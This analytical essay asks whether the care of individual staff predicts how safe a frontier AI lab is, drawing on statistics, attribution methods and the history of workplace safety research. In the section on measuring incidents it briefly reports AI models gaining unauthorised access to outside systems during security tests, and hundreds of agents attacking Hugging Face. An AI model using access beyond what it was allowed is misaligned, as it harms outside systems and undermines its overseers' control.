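# Does the judgment of individual staff predict how safe an AI organisation is?

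## The claim that careful people make safe AI

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People who found labs or advise others on joining them often expect safe systems because of the character of the staff. They reason that careful, well-meaning people will notice dangers and deal with them. Critics answer that companies regularly do things few of their employees would have chosen. Labs themselves say the possible harm is large. Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

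### Who works in a lab, and who decides

Most people in a lab do not work on safety. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, identifies a handful of jobs that aim directly at reducing catastrophic risk. They include technical safety research, AI governance, writing the company's policies for releasing models, and information security, which includes protecting a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model). According to the guide, the overwhelming majority of other jobs speed up the development of more powerful AI, directly through research or indirectly by making the company more successful.

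*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Anthropic's leaders control its model releases. Before each release, the Frontier Red Team examines whether the model could help cyberattackers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and whether its plans are acceptable. A board committee helps oversee safety and security. When the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add little to the risk other companies' systems already pose, the full board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the board, must both approve.

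Safety outcomes are incidents, near misses, and the remaining risk of serious harm. Published policies and good intentions are not outcomes. The remaining risk is the hardest to observe, because a lab can go years without an accident even if a criminal would need only one stolen password to get its model weights.

### Four explanations for a clean record

Suppose a lab releases a model and nobody ever uses it to break into a hospital's computers. The explanation may be personnel. Perhaps a tester felt uneasy about one answer, kept trying, and found that the model would plan such an attack. The explanation may instead be process, meaning written procedures, checks and technical controls that should work the same way whoever is on duty. In that case, a compulsory test would have exposed the fault regardless of who ran it. It may also be governance, the arrangements inside and outside a company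 that determine who may approve, stop or punish. For example, a committee may have refused the release despite protests from the sales department. Or the hazard, which is the harm a system could do if nothing protected against it, may have been low because the model was too poor at hacking to help anyone.

An outsider sees the same clean record in every case, though only the uneasy tester is good evidence for the claim about careful people.

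Real labs combine staff judgment with formal safeguards. People write the tests and sit on the committees, so governance can depend on the people it is meant to restrain. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-sale documents, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that reading is right, how well the trust works as a check depends partly on what the founders and employees want.

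### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that careful, well-meaning staff are enough to make a lab's AI systems safe. The weak claim is that they lower the risk, so if two labs had the same procedures, the same governance and equally hazardous models, the one whose staff were more careful and well-meaning would be safer.

Few people state the strong claim outright, but Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, has come near it when explaining why he left OpenAI. "We really trusted each other and wanted to work together," he told Fortune (2023) about the group that left. He went further in an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, saying that if the person you work for is insincere or dishonest, "it's not going to work". In June 2026, Business Today (2026) reported, he asked "why argue with someone when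 you don't have the same vision" and do not trust them.

These remarks fall short of the strong claim because they concern leaders more than staff, and they treat good character as necessary for safety but not sufficient. Amodei also called for regulation on American television in November 2025, saying it was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making the decisions about AI (Fortune, 2025). That position is odd for someone who thinks good people are enough, unless the concern is only about people at other companies.

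More people openly support the weak claim. 80,000 Hours suggests that an employee can become part of a company's "conscience", especially at a smaller one, by taking harms seriously and discussing them with colleagues. But it says in the same guide that complaints and resignations will often change nothing, and that the hope of influencing a lab's culture "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join.

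Shlegeris (2025) gives a sharper version of the weak claim. *Ten people on the inside* imagines a lab that pays lip service to safety but employs ten people who really worry about misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend). They have little political capital, so anything they introduce must take few resources and stay out of colleagues' way, or the company will undo it. Shlegeris still argues that "Ten is much better than zero" and that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the company's risk.

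The discussion under the essay was mainly about how much influence ten people would have. Shlegeris had sometimes imagined them with 3 per cent of the company's computing power. One participant noted that ten researchers in a thousand are 1 per cent of the headcount, and argued that they could get somewhat more than their share because many of their requests would be plainly reasonable. Another guessed 0.3 per cent, because the company would see their work as less useful than everyone else's. The second participant also doubted that any useful safety measure leaves other people's work undisturbed, and expected little from ten safety researchers picked at random, though more from ten picked well. All of these figures are guesses. Both sides accepted that the ten would care about safety, but they disagreed about whether a company that did not care would give them room to act.

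In a further reply, a commenter exempted Anthropic from the argument, reasoning that many people there would already try to put reasonable safety measures in place and one more would add much less. If so, the weak claim applies most strongly to the first few concerned people in a careless company, and each additional one adds less.

### The argument in four premises

Laid out in steps, the case for relying on careful people looks like this:

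1. Careful people judge danger better.
2. Their judgment shapes what the organisation does.
3. Labs can find such people and keep them.
4. What the organisation does determines how safe its systems are.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 connect careful staff to safe systems. A lab needs premise 3 to act on that connection, since it cannot rely on people it is unable to hire. For the strong claim to be of practical use, all four must hold almost without exception. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise held at nine labs in ten, independently of the others. All four would then hold at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of labs, or about 66 per cent. That is too low for a guarantee against catastrophe, but it would amply support the weak claim, which requires only that careful staff tend to make systems safer.

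The word "careful" in premise 1 covers at least three different qualities. In psychology, conscientiousness is the personality trait of being careful, orderly and dependable. Concern about harm means caring morally whether one's work hurts people. Technical skill is the ability to see what a model can do and how it might fail. An engineer might complete every item on the pre-release checklist and file the results on time without ever wondering whether the company should release the model. That engineer is highly conscientious but has little concern about harm. Evidence that conscientious people work more safely therefore does not necessarily apply to people who worry about AI, or vice versa.

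Advice to applicants mixes these three qualities. 80,000 Hours says that people do more good at a lab if they understand AI risks very well, question the effects of their own work, follow strict security practices, and respond less than most people to incentives and social pressure. The last of these is a fourth quality, closer to independence than to carefulness, since a worried, skilled and orderly person may still go along with colleagues.

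Staff judgment, the subject of premise 2, means what employees notice, what they believe about risk, and what they choose to do about it. It can affect a model through an employee's own work, such as deciding to investigate a strange test result, or through persuading whoever has authority. Amodei's own experience with persuasion casts doubt on the premise. Amodei led the project that produced GPT-3, one of OpenAI's early large language models, but found, according to The Decoder, that people at the top made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and release. If the leader of the main project could not shape those decisions, a junior tester seems unlikely to.

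Other episodes suggest that staff do have influence. The 80,000 Hours page *What should you do next?* tells people already inside the labs that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Its examples include OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. An advice service naturally chooses successes to encourage its readers, so these examples show that influence is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is.

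The most dramatic exercise of staff power reversed a decision by the body responsible for oversight. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in autumn 2023 for alleged dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman came back and replaced the board. The judgment of the staff certainly shaped what the organisation did, but influence makes a lab safer only when the people who have it are right about the danger. Premise 2 therefore helps the argument only together with premise 1.

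Amodei is optimistic about premise 3, at least for Anthropic. When Meta offered AI researchers very large sums, he said that it was trying to buy something money cannot buy, "alignment with the mission", and that many Anthropic employees had turned the offers down. Anthropic made no counteroffers. By contrast, 80,000 Hours records that several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, left in spring 2024 complaining of a lack of support, and that OpenAI then dissolved the team. Both accounts fit a pattern in which concerned people stay where they feel the company is on their side. If that pattern holds, the companies that most need such people would have the fewest of them.

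Premise 4 can fail even at a lab that does everything its staff recommend. 80,000 Hours stresses that nobody yet knows how to build the most powerful future systems safely. A team may therefore apply the best available methods with great care and still produce something dangerous. 80,000 Hours also points out that progress at one lab may push rivals to hurry, and that all the labs face the same commercial pressure to develop more powerful AI quickly, which makes them behave more similarly whatever their staff are like.

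### Responsible employees, irresponsible companies

The opposing view is that a company can be irresponsible even if all its employees are responsible. Pay, selective hiring, information split among staff and the fear of being the only one to object may lead a firm to take a risk that everyone in it would have preferred to avoid, without anyone planning it.

Some critics apply this kind of reasoning to Anthropic. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the company's safety-minded culture does not make it trustworthy, because its leaders have retreated from commitments and its governance is unlikely to hold up under real pressure.

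David Manheim, who has researched safety culture in AI, argues that hiring matters because people build culture. A safety culture is a set of shared habits and norms that lead people to treat safety as part of the job. If a large number of employees do not care about safety, the organisation will not either, even if management wants it to. In his account, employees who care can make good use of audits, standards and formal risk analysis, but without such people safety measures become box-ticking, as when carmakers cheated on emissions tests. On this view, personnel and process together explain safety, because a procedure's value depends on who carries it out.

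Manheim is not optimistic that AI will develop such a culture. People stay careful when they meet a danger often or would suffer from it themselves, but most AI risks are rare, lie in the future, or fall on someone else. Other industries maintain safety habits through checklists and drills, but these deal with present dangers, and for many AI risks there is nothing comparable to rehearse. The field has also drawn its norms from universities, where few researchers expect their work to hurt anyone, and from start-ups that prize speed.

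Manheim and the defenders of the opposing thesis can both be right. A safe lab may need staff who care, but a lab with plenty of them may still be dangerous. If so, the strong claim is false and the weak one could still be true. Early hiring would also matter more than later hiring, because a culture is hard to change once it has formed.

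## What it means for staff to predict safety, and whether safety divides into shares

Someone who asks whether careful staff "predict" a safe lab may be asking about prediction, cause or attribution. The predictive question is whether labs with better staff have better safety outcomes. The causal question is whether a particular lab would become safer if its staff improved. The attribution question is what fraction of a lab's safety is due to its staff. Answering one does not settle the others, and the attribution question may have no single right answer.

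### Prediction, cause and attribution

Staff judgment can predict safety without causing it. Suppose careful people prefer to work at labs that already have strict release procedures, and the procedures alone prevent incidents. Those labs would have more careful staff and fewer incidents, so an insurer could use the quality of a lab's staff to guess how safe it was. But a chief executive who hired more careful people would not reduce incidents.

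Cause and effect can also run the other way. A lab might hire many careful people because its models had become dangerous. Careful staff would then be associated with more incidents, even if they prevented some of them. Epidemiologists meet the same problem when they estimate an attributable fraction, the proportion of cases of a disease that would not have occurred if nobody had ever had a given risk factor. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) points out that defining the fraction by merely comparing people with and without the factor can produce nonsense, such as attributing heart disease to doctor visits.

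*Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025) distinguishes models of causation that address "what if?" from those that address "why does it happen?" Whether better staff would improve a lab is a what-if question about one change. Attribution is closer to asking why something happened, and usually several conditions had to be present together. If an incident needed both a careless tester and a missing check, correcting either would have prevented it, so the whole incident can be attributed to either one.

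The weak claim is a causal one, that careful people lower the risk. The strong claim is about how much risk remains at a lab that has careful people and little else to keep it safe. Neither claim is about what share of a lab's safety comes from its staff, although people often argue as if both were.

### Dividing up the differences between labs

Statisticians who compare the importance of two factors often start with variance, the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean. Instead of asking why one lab is as safe as it is, they ask why labs differ. Let Y be a lab's safety. Its distance from the average lab has a part that goes with staff (S), a part that goes with process (P), a part that arises from the particular combination of the two (I), and a remainder (e). If I and e are uncorrelated with each other and with the other parts, then:

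Var(Y) = Var(S) + Var(P) + 2 Cov(S, P) + Var(I) + Var(e)

- Var(S) is the spread in safety that goes with differences in staff.
- Var(P) is the spread that goes with differences in process.
- Cov(S, P), the covariance, is positive if labs with better people also tend to have better procedures. It is negative if labs with weaker staff make up for it with stricter checks.
- Var(I), the interaction term, is the spread that arises because the effect of staff depends on the process around them. A confidential reporting line, for example, does more at a lab where people are willing to use it.
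- Var(e) is the spread due to luck and everything else.

Geneticists use a similar formula to divide differences between people into genetic and environmental parts, and they disagree about how to treat the covariance between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* describes Dickens and Flynn's basketball example, in which tall, athletic children tend to get more coaching, so their genes and environment both favour them. The entry concludes that it would be wrong to credit the genes with what the coaching added. Lynch and Bourrat, in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, propose instead that differences initially caused by genes should count as genetic, even when they work through the environment.

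The same problem arises in labs. If careful employees demanded a release check and got it, its benefits would count as the staff's contribution under Lynch and Bourrat's rule. If the check came first and attracted careful employees, what those employees did would count as the contribution of process. Two labs with identical staff, checks and records could therefore get opposite results because their histories differ.

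### Why staff could matter and still predict nothing

Var(S) can be close to zero because staff make no difference to safety, or because all the labs have hired much the same people. Statisticians call the second case range restriction. A factor that hardly varies within a group cannot predict differences within that group, even if it has a large effect.

The effect can be large. Suppose that across all technology companies staff quality has a correlation of 0.5 with safety, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suppose also that staff quality varies only one-fifth as much among frontier labs, while each step up in quality brings the same benefit as elsewhere and other influences vary as much as before. The correlation among labs would then be

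0.5 × 0.2 / √(1 − 0.5² + 0.5² × 0.2²) ≈ 0.11

Staff quality would account for 25 per cent of the variance in the wide group and only about 1 per cent among labs. Labs draw partly on the same people. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Meta has tried to hire Anthropic's researchers. How well correlations from workplace studies apply to labs therefore depends on how much lab staff differ. Poor measurement would weaken the correlation further, and no outsider has a good measure of how careful a lab's employees are.

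Even if staff differed a great deal, there are too few labs for a direct test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is based on a pilot exercise in which METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Four companies took part (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). If a researcher ranked those four by staff quality and again by safety, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24, because four companies can be ranked in 24 different orders. A weaker match would be very little evidence that staff quality and safety are related.

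Serious incidents are also rare. If two labs with careful staff each had a 4 per cent chance of a serious incident in a year, and two with careless staff each had an 8 per cent chance, none of the four would have an incident in about 78 years out of 100. To detect the difference by the usual statistical standards (an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm), a researcher would need about 550 lab-years of records for each kind of staff. With two labs of each kind, that would take 275 years, and the labs and their models would have to stay the same throughout.

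Counting smaller incidents would provide more data, but the count depends on how thoroughly a lab searches. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. In August, staff gathering material for METR came across transcripts that the search had missed, and found a fourth case, from January. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as severe. A less diligent lab could have reported none and looked safer. The four cases are also not independent evidence, because they all occurred in tests that the same outside partner had built and that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

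Luck affects how severe an organisation's incidents are, as well as how many it has. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, mentions an attack by hundreds of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had not had an incident that severe, but Benton thought this was "partly a matter of luck".

### A worked example

Even someone who knew every risk exactly would have trouble dividing safety into shares. An imaginary lab whose models are capable of serious harm could have careful staff, an independent check before each release, both or neither. The table shows its chance of a serious incident in a year in each case. In the middle column, the check works regardless of who the staff are. In the right-hand column, it works only if staff report honestly.

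| Protection in place | Check works by itself | Check needs honest staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Careful staff only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Release check only | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.04 | 0.04 |

When the check works by itself, the two protections together reduce the risk from 0.40 to 0.04, a drop of 0.36. If staff come first in the calculation, they reduce the risk from 0.40 to 0.20, which is 56 per cent of the total reduction. If they come last, the check has already reduced the risk to 0.08, and staff remove only another 0.04, or 11 per cent. The staff are equally careful in both calculations, but in the second the check has left them less risk to remove.

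Epidemiologists have met this problem in real data. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes an example from Eide and Gefeller, who introduced this way of counting in 1995. In one study, smoking accounted for 41.2 per cent of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together accounted for 51.2 per cent. Dust's share is the remaining 10.0 per cent if smoking is counted first, but it could be larger if dust is counted first.

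Ferguson and colleagues give two reasons why an earlier measure changes the value of a later one, using diet and blood pressure as causes of stroke. A better diet prevents some strokes that lower blood pressure would also have prevented. It also lowers blood pressure, which leaves less for a later treatment to reduce. Similarly, careful staff at an AI lab may catch a fault that the release check would have found anyway, and they may also build better models, so the check has fewer faults to find.

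Giving each protection the share it would have if it came first does not solve the problem. Staff would get 56 per cent and the check 89 per cent, which adds up to 144 per cent before rounding. Giving each the share it would have if it came last yields 11 per cent for staff and 44 per cent for the check, leaving almost half the reduction unassigned. Subtracting one share from 100 to see what is left can therefore be badly misleading. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar inference about breast cancer, in which figures of about 25 per cent for the main risk factors led people to treat the other 75 per cent as unexplained. In the lab example, someone told that the check accounted for 89 per cent of the reduction might conclude that staff could account for no more than 11 per cent.

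The Shapley value gives shares that always add up to the total. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951 as a fair way to divide what a group has gained together. Each member receives the average of what they add, taken over every order in which the members could join. Members who contribute identically receive equal shares, and a member who never adds anything receives nothing. Here there are two orders, so the staff share is the average of 0.20 and 0.04, which is 0.12 out of 0.36, or 33 per cent. The check's share is the other 67 per cent. The number of orders grows quickly with more factors. Ferguson and colleagues studied ten risk factors for stroke, which have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so they averaged over a random sample of them.

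The average still depends on the scale used to measure risk. Careful staff halve the risk with or without the check, and the check cuts it to a fifth whether or not the staff are careful. On a logarithmic scale, which treats equal proportional cuts as equal, staff account for 30 per cent of the reduction whether they or the check come first. The order stops mattering only because of this choice of scale.

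Now suppose the check consists of outside reviewers who see only the test results staff send them. If staff hide bad results, the reviewers approve everything, and the check by itself leaves the risk at 0.40. Staff still account for 56 per cent of the reduction when counted first, but when counted last they now account for all of it, taking the risk from 0.40 to 0.04. Their average share rises from 33 to 78 per cent. This time, no choice of scale makes their share independent of the order, because the check reduces risk only if staff are honest.

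The lab with both protections has a risk of 0.04 in either case, so an observer could watch it for decades without learning whether the staff share was 33 or 78 per cent. The share depends on what would happen at a lab with the same check and dishonest staff, which the observer never sees. Even a share of 78 per cent does not support the strong claim, because a lab with careful staff and no check would still have a serious incident about once every five years.

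### Lewontin's argument

The geneticist Richard Lewontin described the general difficulty in 1974, during a dispute over whether genes explained differences in IQ, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). If two men lay bricks, he argued, each man's contribution can be measured by counting his bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. When causes interact, there is no fact about how much of a single result each one produced.

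Researchers had tried to avoid the problem by asking how much of the variation in height was associated with genetic variation, rather than how much of one person's height came from genes. Lewontin objected that this is a different question, and that its answer holds only for the population the researchers measured.

If there are four labs, one for each row of the table's middle column, staff account for about 18 per cent of the variance in their risk, the check for 73 per cent and the interaction for 8 per cent. If a law then obliges every lab to adopt the check, each lab's risk is either 0.08 or 0.04, and staff account for 100 per cent of the variance. If every lab hires careful staff instead, staff account for none of it. The effects of careful staff and the check are the same in all three cases.

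The staff share of the variance also does not indicate how much variation would disappear if all labs had the same staff. If all four labs had careless staff, two would have a risk of 0.40 and two a risk of 0.08. The variance would rise from 0.0196 to 0.0256, because a check matters more where staff are careless. Lewontin showed that fixing genes or environment can increase variation in the same way.

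A large share is also a poor guide to what other measures could achieve. A trait can have a heritability of 1, meaning that all the variation in a population is associated with genetic differences, and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Lewontin noted that if this were not so, doctors could never treat inherited metabolic disorders. Likewise, differences in staff might account for every existing difference in safety between labs, and a new safeguard could still make all the labs far safer.

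Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction, which gives the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. In fruit flies, experimenters raised the same genetic lines at three temperatures and counted how many larvae survived. Many of the lines changed rank, so the best at one temperature was not the best at another. The table of risks above is a norm of reaction for an imaginary lab, and nobody has one for real labs.

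Lewontin allowed an exception for cases where effects simply add, which here would mean that careful staff removed the same amount of risk under every process, and each process removed the same amount whoever the staff were. The size of each effect would then not depend on which labs a researcher studied. But a small interaction in the available data does not establish that the effects add, because factors that interact strongly over a wide range of conditions may barely interact over a narrow one. If all labs have similar procedures, for example, their records cannot show how their staff would behave under very different ones.

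According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of biology accept that measures of heritability have very limited uses. Some disagree, including Jonathan Egeland, who argues that a heritability above zero makes it more likely that genetic differences at least partly cause the differences in the trait. His argument is compatible with much of what Lewontin said. Similarly, if staff accounted for some of the variance in safety between labs, that would be a reason to think that staff matter, but a poor guide to how much they would matter at a lab run differently.

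### Shares as a guide to spending

Managers and funders may only want to know whether to spend the next million on recruitment or on checks. Shares that depend on order are useful for that decision, because a lab adds its protections in some order. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* makes a similar point about public health programmes that introduce measures one at a time.

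In the example where the check works by itself, hiring careful staff would cut an unprotected lab's yearly risk by 20 percentage points. Adopting the check instead would cut it by 32 points, so if the two cost the same, the lab should start with the check. Careful staff would then remove only another 4 points, and the lab might do better to spend the money elsewhere. If the check depends on honest reporting, the lab should hire careful staff first, because they reduce risk at once and the check achieves nothing until staff are honest.

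This reply succeeds, but only for shares measured from a lab's present position. A lab either has the check already or does not, so no lab could make a purchase that corresponds to the Shapley average of 33 per cent. The average is better suited to dividing a bonus between the people who hired the staff and the people who designed the check. To decide what to spend, a lab also needs at least rough estimates of the risks in the table, and for real labs even the risk with both protections in place is uncertain.

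### Labs whose models cannot do much harm

So far the example has held hazard fixed. Another lab might have models so weak that every risk in the table's middle column falls to a tenth. With careless staff and no check, its yearly chance of a serious incident would be 0.04, the same as at the lab with dangerous models, careful staff and a check. Someone who compared the two labs' records would conclude that neither staff nor checks made any difference.

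If the lab with weak models also had careful staff and the check, the three factors together would reduce the risk from 0.40 to 0.004. Averaged over the six orders in which the factors can be added, staff account for 20 per cent of the reduction, the check for 36 per cent and weak models for 44 per cent. The staff share was 33 per cent when hazard was fixed, and it has fallen even though careful staff still halve the risk.

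Weak models also protect a lab only until it builds stronger ones, which labs are working to do. If this lab trained models as capable as the other's, its risk would rise tenfold, to 0.04, with the same staff and the same check. Comparing two labs' staff fairly would require labs with equally capable models, which leaves fewer than four to compare.

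## Personality, carefulness and accidents at work

The argument's first premise is that careful people judge danger better. AI labs have produced almost no data on this, but factories have long kept injury records, which psychologists have used to study whether personality makes some workers more likely to have accidents. Their research provides a good deal of evidence about conscientiousness, some about knowledge, and very little about concern about harm.

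### The accident-prone worker

During the First World War, Greenwood and Woods counted minor accidents among women in British munitions factories. They reported in 1919 that a fairly small proportion of the women had most of the accidents. Chance alone produces some unevenness of this kind. If 1,000 equally careful workers averaged one accident each, about 368 would have none and about 80 would have three or more, purely by chance. Those 80 people, 8 per cent of the workforce, would have about 26 per cent of the accidents.

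Newbold (1927), in *Practical Applications of the Statistics of Repeated Events, Particularly to Industrial Accidents*, explains how Greenwood and the statistician Udny Yule tried to separate luck from lasting differences. Perhaps every woman had the same chance of an accident, or perhaps having one accident changed her chance of having another. Or each woman might have had her own constant liability, higher for some than for others. If everyone has the same chance, the variance in the number of accidents per worker equals the mean. If liability differs between workers, the variance is larger:

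Variance in accidents = mean number of accidents + variance in liability

The assumption that some women were more likely to have accidents than others fitted the records best, and fitted reasonably well in 14 groups of women. The assumption that all the women were equally likely to have accidents did not fit. Greenwood and Woods also found a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.7 between the number of accidents a woman had in one three-month period and the number she had in the next.

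Newbold then collected records from 8,962 men and women in 39 groups, who had 16,188 accidents. She counted every injury treated at the factory, however slight. She chose groups whose work was as uniform as possible, but conceded that perfect uniformity was very hard to find in a factory. A woman with a sharper tool than her neighbour's would have more cuts in both periods, whatever her character. Newbold thought that personal tendency explained some of the differences, but that mass records could not show how much.

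Rodgers and Blanchard (1993), in *Accident Proneness*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, point out that Greenwood and Woods put repeated accidents down to personality without measuring anyone's personality. In 1939 Farmer and Chambers compared the accident records of 128 bus drivers over five years with their scores on several psychological tests. The correlations were low, and none was statistically significant. Farmer and Chambers then compared the drivers with the best and worst scores on a test of coordination, found significant differences in three of the five years, and declared accident proneness "an established fact". Rodgers and Blanchard object that coordination is hardly a personality trait, and that Farmer and Chambers had not shown that the two groups faced similar risks on the road.

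In 1975 Sanders and Hofmann used personality measures to identify which military aviators had contributed to an accident, and correctly classified 86 per cent of their sample. When they repeated the study a year later, no single trait consistently distinguished the pilots who had had accidents. Rodgers and Blanchard knew of no controlled study in which psychological screening had reduced accidents. They also cite a 1981 conclusion that the people who have repeated accidents are mostly different from year to year, so dismissing this year's group would do little to reduce next year's accidents.

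These failures are stronger evidence against screening than against the premise that some workers are more likely to have accidents than others. Such differences may exist even if no test can detect them in advance. But a lab that wants to rely on careful people has to find them, and a century of attempts in simpler workplaces gives little reason to think an interview would identify them.

### From the worker to the workplace

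The historian John Burnham describes the idea's rise and decline in Rorotoko's *Accident Prone* (2009). Supervisors took to it quickly because many had already noticed that a few people seemed to have a large share of the accidents. Burnham quotes British industrial psychologists on a boy who had five minor accidents in a particularly dangerous job. They picked him for a transfer, but before he could be moved, he lost his hand in a machine he was cleaning. The managing director had doubted the value of such a detailed survey, but after the accident the factory moved workers like the boy quickly out of dangerous jobs. A transfer would have protected him, but someone else would still have had to clean the machine.

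Engineers eventually dealt with the problem by protecting everyone, so nobody had to identify the careless driver or the curious child. They built cars designed to keep even a drunk driver alive in a crash, and safety caps that keep toddlers out of medicine bottles. These measures also avoided the discrimination in hiring and driving that had begun to trouble experts.

Cameron, in *Accident proneness*, notes that for about 20 years every reviewer had concluded that accident-prone people contribute little to the total number of accidents, and that better machines and safety equipment do more good than trying to identify such people. A book then argued forcefully and at length for identifying them, but Cameron found its arguments not well founded. Hofmann, Burke and Zohar (2017), in *100 Years of Occupational Safety Research*, describe how research moved from basic protections and the analysis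 of single jobs to studying workers, groups and organisations together.

Much of the newer research measures safety climate, which is employees' shared perception of how much their organisation values safety in practice. Researchers survey workers on matters such as whether managers act on safety problems, whether training is adequate, and whether the workload forces people to take short cuts. They may analyse each worker's answers separately or average the answers of a work group whose members largely agree.

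### Ninety studies of workplace safety

Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, compared personality with safety climate in a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies. They searched for peer-reviewed research published up to September 2008 and found 90 usable studies, in settings including steel mills, hospitals and fishing boats. They left out driving accidents because many studies mix driving for work with private driving, and because the causes seem to differ. They treated safe behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment or reporting a hazard, as a separate outcome from accidents and injuries.

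A questionnaire never measures a trait perfectly, and the error makes correlations look weaker than they are. Christian and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each correlation by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities multiplied together. A reliability of 1 would mean no random error. For conscientiousness and accidents, using the average reliabilities in the study, the correction is

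−0.22 / √(0.896 × 0.784) ≈ −0.26

They made no such correction for accidents taken from official records. The corrected figure estimates how strongly the trait itself is related to accidents. An employer using a real questionnaire would get a figure closer to −0.22.

The table gives the main corrected correlations. The square of a correlation is the share of variance explained, meaning how much of the variation in one quantity goes with variation in the other, whatever the cause.

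| What the studies measured | Outcome | Evidence | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness, person by person | Safe behaviour | 5 samples, 1,317 people | 0.18 | 3% |
| Conscientiousness, person by person | Accidents | 4 samples, 852 people | −0.26 | 7% |
| Safety climate, person by person | Safe behaviour | 31 samples, 15,327 people | 0.49 | 24% |
| Safety climate, person by person | Accidents | 27 samples, 27,639 people | −0.14 | 2% |
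| Safety climate, by group | Safe behaviour | 10 samples, 598 groups | 0.51 | 26% |
| Safety climate, by group | Accidents | 13 samples, 421 groups | −0.39 | 15% |

Explaining seven per cent of the variance in accidents can matter a good deal in practice. Suppose half of a workforce is careful and half careless, and half of all the workers have an accident in a given year. With a correlation of −0.26 between carefulness and accidents, 37 per cent of the careful workers would have an accident, against 63 per cent of the careless ones. An employer would be glad of that difference, though more than a third of the careful workers would still have an accident.

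The evidence for the figure is weak. In at least three of the four samples, people reported both their own personality and their own accidents, and one of those samples was made up of college students. Christian and colleagues also counted questionnaires about lapses of attention as measures of conscientiousness, and someone who has recently had an accident may well describe herself as absent-minded because of it.

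The correlation of −0.26 is also stronger than their own theory predicts. In their model, personality affects accidents only by changing behaviour. Conscientiousness had a correlation of 0.18 with safe behaviour, which had a correlation of −0.31 with accidents, so the correlation between conscientiousness and accidents should be about 0.18 × −0.31, or −0.06. The gap may arise because the figures came from different samples, because people judged their own records, or because conscientious workers avoid accidents in ways that the measures of safe behaviour missed. Four samples are too few to tell, and −0.26 is probably best read as a sign that carefulness helps, but by an uncertain amount.

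Safety knowledge, such as knowing how to handle hazardous chemicals, had a much closer relationship with safe behaviour, with a correlation of 0.61. The correlation for safety motivation, the willingness to make an effort to work safely, was 0.57. Between knowledge and accidents it was only −0.11, in three samples with 461 people, and the margin of error included zero. Christian and colleagues found no studies of whether conscientious workers know more about safety, so their model used a figure of zero from research on learning in general. If that figure holds for safety, hiring orderly and dependable people would not give a company staff who understand the hazards, and premise 1 requires staff who can recognise a danger as well as follow the rules about it.

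### Why figures for people and groups are not comparable

Averaging over a group can raise a correlation even when nothing about the workplace changes. The accident figures in the table are therefore not a reliable ranking of group climate (15 per cent), conscientiousness (7 per cent) and individual views of climate (2 per cent).

Suppose that one-fifth of the variance in workers' opinions of the climate comes from differences between groups, and that the same is true of accidents. The other four-fifths is individual quirks and luck. Suppose also that the groups' underlying climates and accident rates have a correlation of −0.7. Measured person by person, the correlation is diluted to

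0.2 × −0.7 = −0.14

Now average the workers in groups of five. The quirks and the luck partly cancel out, and their variance falls from 0.8 to 0.8 / 5 = 0.16, while the differences between groups stay at 0.2. The correlation becomes

−0.14 / (0.2 + 0.16) ≈ −0.39

These invented workplaces reproduce both real figures for climate and accidents, though each calculation uses the same workers, climate and accidents. The real difference may also have other causes. Christian and colleagues suggest that perceptions have more influence when a whole group shares them. The data sources also differed. In the climate studies, 92 per cent of the outcomes measured person by person came from workers' own reports, while 64 per cent of those measured by group came from records or outside observers.

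Comparisons at a single level are fairer, and in these neither climate nor conscientiousness is clearly the better predictor. Among individuals, climate explains 24 per cent of the variance in safe behaviour and conscientiousness explains 3 per cent. For accidents, conscientiousness explains 7 per cent and climate 2 per cent, but the margin of error on the correlation for conscientiousness (−0.40 to −0.11) overlaps with the margin for climate.

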